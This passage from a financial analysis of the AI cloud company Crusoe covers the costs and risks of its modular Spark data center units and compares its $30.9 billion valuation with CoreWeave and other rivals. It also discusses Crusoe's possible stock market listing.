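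Building units in advance saves time because Crusoe can make them while it waits for permits and power. But it could end up with finished units and nowhere to put them, and any chips already installed would lose value in the meantime.

### Costs, repairs and competitors

Cavness says Crusoe can set up Spark units "cheaper and faster" than ordinary buildings. Crusoe hasn't published a price, so outsiders can check only the speed. Repeating one design in a factory saves money, but a small site spreads the cost of fencing, fiber and electrical work over fewer chips, so Spark units could cost more or less per chip than ordinary buildings.

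A somewhat higher price might not matter much. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the total cost, so if Spark cost 20% more than a campus, not counting chips, the total would rise by only about 6%. At the five-year prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected, a megawatt that opened six months earlier would bring in roughly $5 million to $9 million in those six months. Sean Farney of JLL, a real estate firm that works with data center owners, told Forbes that earning revenue sooner is a main attraction of modular data centers.

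Repairs are harder at scattered sites. If 9% of chips fail each year, the rate McNulty cited, a unit with 500 GPUs would have about 45 failures a year, or nearly one a week. A site with 24 units would have about three a day, enough to justify employing its own technicians. A single unit at a hospital would have too few, so a technician would have to travel there, or broken chips would stay in place until the next visit. Inference makes this easier because the software can send requests to the remaining chips, and Crusoe can install spares.

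Each unit also needs protection. At Bernstein's prices, 500 GPUs and their servers cost about $24 million. An AI company may worry even more about its model, which a thief could copy from poorly secured equipment. Large campuses spread the cost of guards and fences over many chips, so they pay little per chip. Crusoe can encrypt the data and group its units, but customers with the most valuable models may still prefer a campus.

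Crusoe also has plenty of competitors. Forbes lists Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Equinix as companies that have sold modular data centers for years, and InfraPartners, Fermi and BluSky AI as newer ones. Cavness says Spark is better suited to AI. Crusoe's stronger advantage may be that it rents out the chips inside, so it can fill units without finding buyers for them. But rival cloud companies can do the same with units from Vertiv or Schneider, and Crusoe could have bought those instead of building a factory. Making its own gives it more control over timing, as with the switchgear it has made since buying Easter-Owens.

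JLL expects yearly sales of modular data centers to grow from $11 billion in 2025 to $48 billion in 2030, or about 34% a year. If modular data centers cost as much per megawatt as a campus does without chips, $48 billion would buy about 3.4 GW. Crusoe's factory would then need nearly 30% of the world market to sell 1 GW a year. That is a large share for a newcomer, though Crusoe could keep many of the units for its own cloud.

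Forbes suggests that Spark would protect Crusoe if companies build too many large campuses. A small unit puts less money at risk, and Crusoe could move it to a better site. But a glut would also leave cheap space in the large campuses, and their owners would compete for inference customers. Spark would then be useful mainly to customers who need computing in a particular place.

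## How does the price compare with rivals' prices, and could Crusoe go public?

Series F investors valued Crusoe at about 14 times its forecast 2026 revenue, while in November the stock market valued CoreWeave at about twice its forecast revenue for the year. The gap is smaller when debt is included, and Crusoe can look cheaper than CoreWeave relative to signed contracts. Crusoe has talked to banks about a stock market listing since late 2025, but no public filing had appeared by early December 2026.

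### The figures side by side

CoreWeave is the most useful comparison because it publishes accounts and, like Crusoe, started in crypto mining. Its financial figures below come from its third-quarter results, as summarized in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). The value of its shares comes from *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (trend.at, 2026), and its power figures come from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (Telecompaper, 2026) covers Nebius, a listed AI cloud company based in Amsterdam. Lambda is private, like Crusoe, and publishes no accounts. A dash means no reliable recent figure is available.

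| | Crusoe | CoreWeave | Nebius | Lambda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share value | $30.9 billion (17 September 2026) | $27 billion (10 November 2026) | — | — |
| Debt | Total not public; known loans of up to $2 billion, plus $9.6 billion at Abilene | $46.9 billion (30 September 2026) | — | Total not public; one loan of about $1 billion in 2026 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Not public | $3.66 billion | $981 million | Not public |
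| Revenue, 2026 | $2.2 billion (forecast from August 2025) | $13.0 to $13.3 billion (forecast from November 2026) | $1.96 billion in nine months | Not public |
| Contracted revenue | Over $140 billion (September 2026) | $132.5 billion (30 September 2026) | — | — |
| Power in operation | About 1.2 GW (November 2026, estimate) | Over 1.7 GW (November 2026) | — | — |
| Power under contract | Over 6 GW (September 2026) | Over 4.6 GW (November 2026) | — | — |

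CoreWeave has about 37% of its contracted power running, compared with about a fifth at Crusoe. CoreWeave's debt was more than $50 billion in June, according to trend.at, but its balance sheet showed $46.9 billion in September, even though it borrowed more over the summer. The higher figure, from the data firm LSEG, may include obligations such as leases.

Nebius probably earned more in the third quarter than Crusoe did in all of 2025. It reported $466 million of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out interest, tax and the falling value of its chips. Those costs are large for a company that rents out chips, and ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reports that Nebius made a net loss of $37.5 million. Delayed data centers are a problem for Nebius too, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026).

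### Price compared with revenue

Investors usually compare companies by dividing price by profit. That doesn't work here, because CoreWeave has never made a profit and Crusoe's results are secret. They divide by revenue instead:

Crusoe: $30.9 billion ÷ $2.2 billion = about 14

CoreWeave: $27 billion ÷ $13.15 billion = about 2

A high ratio can mean that a company is overpriced, or that buyers expect its revenue to grow quickly. Most of Crusoe's campuses will not earn rent until 2027 or later, so its 2026 revenue is a poor measure of what the investors were buying. The $2.2 billion forecast is also old, and Crusoe may have replaced it.

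The two prices come from different dates, and CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October. If the shares were worth $27 billion after that drop, they were worth at least about $45 billion when Crusoe announced its round, or about 3.5 times the revenue CoreWeave then expected for the year. Crusoe's investors still paid four times as much per dollar of revenue. But Crusoe as a whole seemed cheaper than CoreWeave when they invested, and two months later it was more expensive, although its own price hadn't changed.

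### Counting the debt

Share value is a flawed way to compare companies because it leaves out what they owe. For example, two identical houses are each worth $500,000, but one owner has no mortgage and the other owes $400,000. The second owner's stake is worth only $100,000, even though both houses would cost a buyer the same.

Enterprise value corrects for this by adding debt to the value of the shares and subtracting cash. CoreWeave's shares and debt come to about $74 billion, or 5.6 times its 2026 revenue, though subtracting its cash would lower that somewhat. Crusoe's figure depends on which loans count. Its enterprise value is about $29 billion if we include only its known company loans and assume it still holds the $3.9 billion it raised. Adding all the debt on Oracle's campus at Abilene brings it to about $39 billion.

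| Yardstick | Crusoe | CoreWeave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share value ÷ 2026 revenue | 14 | 2.1 |
| Enterprise value ÷ 2026 revenue | 13 to 18 | 5.6 |
| Share value ÷ contracted revenue | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Enterprise value ÷ contracted revenue | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.56 |

Crusoe is worth slightly more than CoreWeave by share value, but CoreWeave is worth about twice as much by enterprise value. Relative to revenue, Crusoe is about seven times as expensive as CoreWeave by share value and two or three times as expensive by enterprise value. Relative to contracted revenue, the two are priced about equally by share value, but Crusoe is half as expensive or less by enterprise value.

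The last row makes Crusoe look better than it should, because enterprise value counts debt only once a company has borrowed it. CoreWeave has already bought many of the chips it needs to serve its contracts, and its $46.9 billion includes the loans for them. Crusoe hasn't finished most of its buildings, so much of its borrowing is still to come.

The Abilene loans are also hard to account for. Leaving them out ignores borrowing that supports part of Crusoe's income, but including them all attributes to Crusoe the full debt on buildings it only partly owns. Lenders also seem to have less of a claim on Crusoe for those loans than CoreWeave's lenders have on CoreWeave. CoreWeave itself is liable for $41.6 billion of its debt, according to Global Data Center Hub.

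### Comparing a landlord with a chip-rental company

Even if the figures were exact, the price-to-revenue ratio would make a company that develops data center campuses look expensive next to one that rents out chips. At Epoch AI's prices, a megawatt of data center costs about $14 million without chips and $44 million with them. A landlord might collect $1.6 million a year in rent for a megawatt without chips, while a cloud company might collect $14 million a year for a megawatt with them, which is near the middle of the range for five-year contracts.

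If each business were worth exactly what it cost to build, the landlord would be worth almost nine times its yearly revenue and the cloud company about three times. The landlord's buildings last for decades and its tenant pays most of the running costs, so each dollar of rent leaves more for the owners, and the higher multiple doesn't mean the landlord is more overpriced.

This only partly explains Crusoe's price, because Crusoe forecast that nearly all of its $2.2 billion in 2026 revenue would come from its cloud business. It will matter more as the campuses open and rent makes up more of Crusoe's revenue.

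Contract totals have the opposite bias, since a dollar due in 15 years is worth much less than a dollar due next year. If Crusoe's $140 billion arrived in equal payments over 15 years, it would be worth about $71 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. CoreWeave's $132.5 billion, paid over five years, would be worth about $100 billion. But CoreWeave has to spend far more of that money on chips.

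Aligned Data Centers, a large private developer, might be a better comparison for Crusoe's campus business. In October 2025 a group that included BlackRock, Nvidia and MGX agreed to buy Aligned at an enterprise value of about $40 billion. Aligned had about 5 GW running or planned, so the price was roughly $8 million per megawatt. Crusoe has about 3.8 GW under contract, excluding Oracle's campus, which it shares with partners, and a campus it agreed to sell to Google. At Aligned's price, that capacity would be worth about $30 billion, very close to Crusoe's valuation. The match is partly luck, because Aligned had many working data centers and some of Crusoe's 3.8 GW is cloud capacity. Still, it suggests that the September price was within the range that buyers had recently paid for similar businesses.

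### What CoreWeave told private investors

Crusoe's investors saw forecasts that the public has not seen. CoreWeave's history gives some indication of how reliable such forecasts are. In autumn 2024, CoreWeave told private investors that its revenue would quadruple to $8 billion in 2025 and that its cash burn would shrink to $4 billion, according to confidential documents described in The Information's *CoreWeave Faces Reality Check on Bullish Growth Forecasts*.

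CoreWeave's 2025 revenue was $5.13 billion, 36% below the forecast but still more than two and a half times the previous year's. It should easily pass $8 billion in 2026, about a year later than forecast.

The cash forecast looks worse. CoreWeave's free cash flow was negative by $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $5.7 billion in the second and $7.5 billion in the third, so it used more cash in each quarter than it had planned to use in all of 2025. Part of the reason is that it kept winning customers, and a company like this needs more cash as it sells more. CoreWeave (2025) reported more than $55 billion of contracted revenue in September 2025, and a year later it had well over twice that.

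Crusoe has already missed one forecast. During 2025, it roughly halved its revenue projection for the year to $500 million, and a source still gave that figure in December, according to ION Analytics' *Crusoe monitored for 2026 IPO as company evaluates options* (2025). If revenue in 2026 fell short by the same proportion as CoreWeave's did in 2025, it would be about $1.4 billion, and the Series F investors would have paid 22 times revenue instead of 14.

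### CoreWeave's shares since its listing

CoreWeave sold shares at $40 in March 2025, which valued it at about $23 billion. The price rose above $180 that June and was down to $85.28 on 5 December 2025, according to ION Analytics.

In April 2026 Jane Street, the trading firm that later signed with Crusoe, agreed to buy $6 billion of computing from CoreWeave. It also bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares at $109 each, which made it one of the five largest shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026). A customer that also invests in its supplier gives it money to build with and gains if it does well, but could lose both its investment and its computing supply if the supplier fails.

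Jane Street's investment in CoreWeave has gone badly so far. CoreWeave's third-quarter loss of $709 million, or $1.27 a share, implies about 558 million shares. At a total value of $27 billion, each was worth about $48 in November. If Jane Street still held all its shares, its $1 billion investment was worth about $440 million. The investment loss doesn't change what Jane Street owes CoreWeave for computing. It also didn't stop Jane Street from agreeing to spend over twice as much with Crusoe, though that agreement came before the October fall.

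Debt set off the fall in CoreWeave's shares. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) reported that they lost 25% in a week in mid-October. Credit swaps insure lenders against a borrower's default, and at 1,000 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $1 million a year. If lenders could expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, that price would correspond to a default risk of about 17% a year. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers charge extra when investors are nervous.

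Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 16%, and describes a wider fear that rising interest rates were making capital hard to get. CoreWeave said it would not issue more unsecured debt at such yields through 2027. It was still planning a loan tied to customer contracts, and early talks suggested a rate of 7% to 7.5%.

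Because CoreWeave has so much debt, a 40% fall in its shares reduced the value of the whole business by only about 20%. The shares rose after the November results but were falling again by 25 November, when *CoreWeave-Aktie erneut im Ausverkauf* (2026) described them as in free fall despite impressive growth. Anyone who bought at the listing and held on had gained perhaps 20% by early November, after the price had more than quadrupled and then lost most of that gain.

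### The case that $30.9 billion is too high

Few outsiders have published a view on Crusoe's price, so the case against it comes mostly from people who doubt the whole industry. Dina quotes an unnamed analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" in the week it reported record revenue. Global Data Center Hub points out that CoreWeave's third-quarter interest bill, $846 million, was more than twice its adjusted operating income, and that the company expected interest to exceed that income again in the fourth quarter. It adds that CoreWeave's margins depend on prices that are high because chips are scarce, and that more supply would lower those prices.

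Investors who apply that view to Crusoe have reason to pay less than the September price. Crusoe needs the same lenders, and more of its capacity is unfinished. trend.at cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft, one of Crusoe's main customers, has tightened its supervision of some projects run by AI cloud companies to concentrate on its own projects. It also describes fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will lead to stricter rules for new data centers.

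The rent is another reason to doubt the price. The owners of Oracle's campus might keep less than $300 million a year after loan payments. If all of Crusoe's contracted capacity earned money at the same rate, and Crusoe owned every building outright, it would keep less than $1.5 billion a year. The valuation is more than 20 times that, and most of the income is years away. This comparison understates the owners' return, because they also gain as the loans are paid down, but rent alone can hardly justify the price. The Series F investors must also be counting on profits from the cloud business, or from sites that have no customer yet.

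An unnamed source told ION Analytics in December 2025 that Crusoe would struggle to win large corporate contracts without more capital. That concern is much weaker now that Crusoe has raised $3.9 billion and reportedly signed Jane Street.

### The case that it is too low

The Series F investors evidently believe that Crusoe will be worth more than they paid, and the lead investors had seen its accounts for years. A source close to the company told ION Analytics that Crusoe's projections showed it could come to generate significant cash, and that investors who waited might miss out. The source probably had an interest in the listing, and CoreWeave's example is a reason to be careful with projections. At least some people thought a higher price was possible in March, when there was talk of a valuation as high as $40 billion.

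Analysts at the investment bank Truist said worries about AI cloud companies' financing were exaggerated, according to trend.at. They argued that higher prices and larger customer prepayments reduce the need for outside money. CoreWeave's results give this argument some support. The company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, and money from customers is usually cheaper than borrowing, which costs CoreWeave 7.9% on average.

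CoreWeave's managers also reported that prices rose by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Older Nvidia chips rented for 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter, though pessimists about chip lifetimes had predicted the opposite. Crusoe Cloud should benefit when it renews short contracts, but long ones such as Jane Street's probably have fixed prices. Crusoe also pays more for chips when they are scarce.

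The best argument for the valuation is Crusoe's signed contracts. If Crusoe delivers on all of them, it will bring in about $9.3 billion a year, and $30.9 billion is only 3.3 times that. Delivering on them will take tens of billions of dollars in new loans and probably more share sales, which would dilute today's shareholders. But its tenants can pay, and unlike CoreWeave, Crusoe doesn't have to replace the chips in their buildings.

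Events since September have favored the pessimists. In November, investors could buy shares in CoreWeave, which had more power running and about six times the revenue, for less than the Series F price implied for Crusoe. Crusoe's price was defensible when it was set, but the company would probably have struggled to get it two months later. If Crusoe's value had fallen by 40%, as CoreWeave's did, it would have been about $18.5 billion.

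### The talks about a listing

ION Analytics reported in early December 2025 that Crusoe was discussing a listing with banks and might go ahead in 2026. Crusoe had not chosen a lead bank. Lochmiller, speaking at a UBS conference in Arizona, would not comment on the timing but called the public markets an "interesting way" to fund the company.

Axios reported in March 2026 that investors saw Crusoe as a candidate to go public that year. In September, *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* noted a later Axios report that the company had met investment bankers, including some from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, about a listing in the near future. Companies often meet several banks before hiring any, so the meetings show only that Crusoe is seriously interested in listing.

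Forge Global's *Crusoe IPO*, updated in late October, states that Crusoe had not filed to go public or publicly endorsed a plan to do so. No filing has been reported since. Crusoe could still have filed, because American regulators let companies submit a first draft confidentially. But it would have to publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so by early December a listing in 2026 was very unlikely.

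Crusoe had less need to go public after the funding round, and the fall in CoreWeave's shares made a listing less attractive. Lambda may also have chosen to wait. It had hired Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Citi to prepare a listing for as early as the first half of 2026, but Forge still classed it as a private company that autumn.

Waiting to go public also has drawbacks. Crusoe needs much more equity for its campuses, and a listed company can sell new shares quickly. CoreWeave, for example, plans to sell up to 35 million. Crusoe's employees and early investors also want a way to sell their shares. But if Crusoe listed below $206 a share, the September investors would have a paper loss.

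### What a listing document would disclose

To list in the United States, Crusoe would have to file a registration statement, normally on Form S-1. The most important part would be its audited accounts, which would show its revenue, losses, cash and debts. A company with revenue below $1.235 billion in its last financial year can provide two years of accounts instead of three. Crusoe would qualify on its 2025 revenue but would lose the option once it completed a year with revenue at the level it forecast for 2026.

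The notes to Crusoe's accounts would remove much of the guesswork about the $140 billion. Accounting rules treat leases and services separately. For leases, Crusoe would have to show the payments due in each of the next five years and the total after that. For cloud contracts, it would have to report the value of the services it had yet to provide and when it expected to earn that revenue. The two totals might not add up to $140 billion, which Crusoe calculates in its own way. EconoTimes points out that part of CoreWeave's total depends on whether CoreWeave has the capacity and delivers the service.

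The accounts would also show which project companies Crusoe controls, what it has guaranteed, and over how many years it spreads the cost of its chips. Crusoe would have to describe its dependence on any customer whose loss would seriously hurt it, and file its most important contracts. It could redact prices and other sensitive terms, so readers might learn when a tenant can cancel but not how much the tenant pays per megawatt.

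The document would also name everyone who owns more than 5% of the shares, give the terms on which preferred stock converts, and list significant business with directors and large shareholders. That list would probably include Crusoe's purchases from Redwood Materials, since Redwood's founder sits on Crusoe's board, and Crusoe's dealings with Nvidia if Nvidia owns more than 5%.

A listing document rarely contains a revenue forecast like the one CoreWeave gave its private investors, because the American law that gives companies some protection from lawsuits over wrong forecasts does not cover a first sale of shares to the public. Outsiders would therefore learn what Crusoe has earned and the contracts it has signed, but would still have to estimate for themselves what it will earn.
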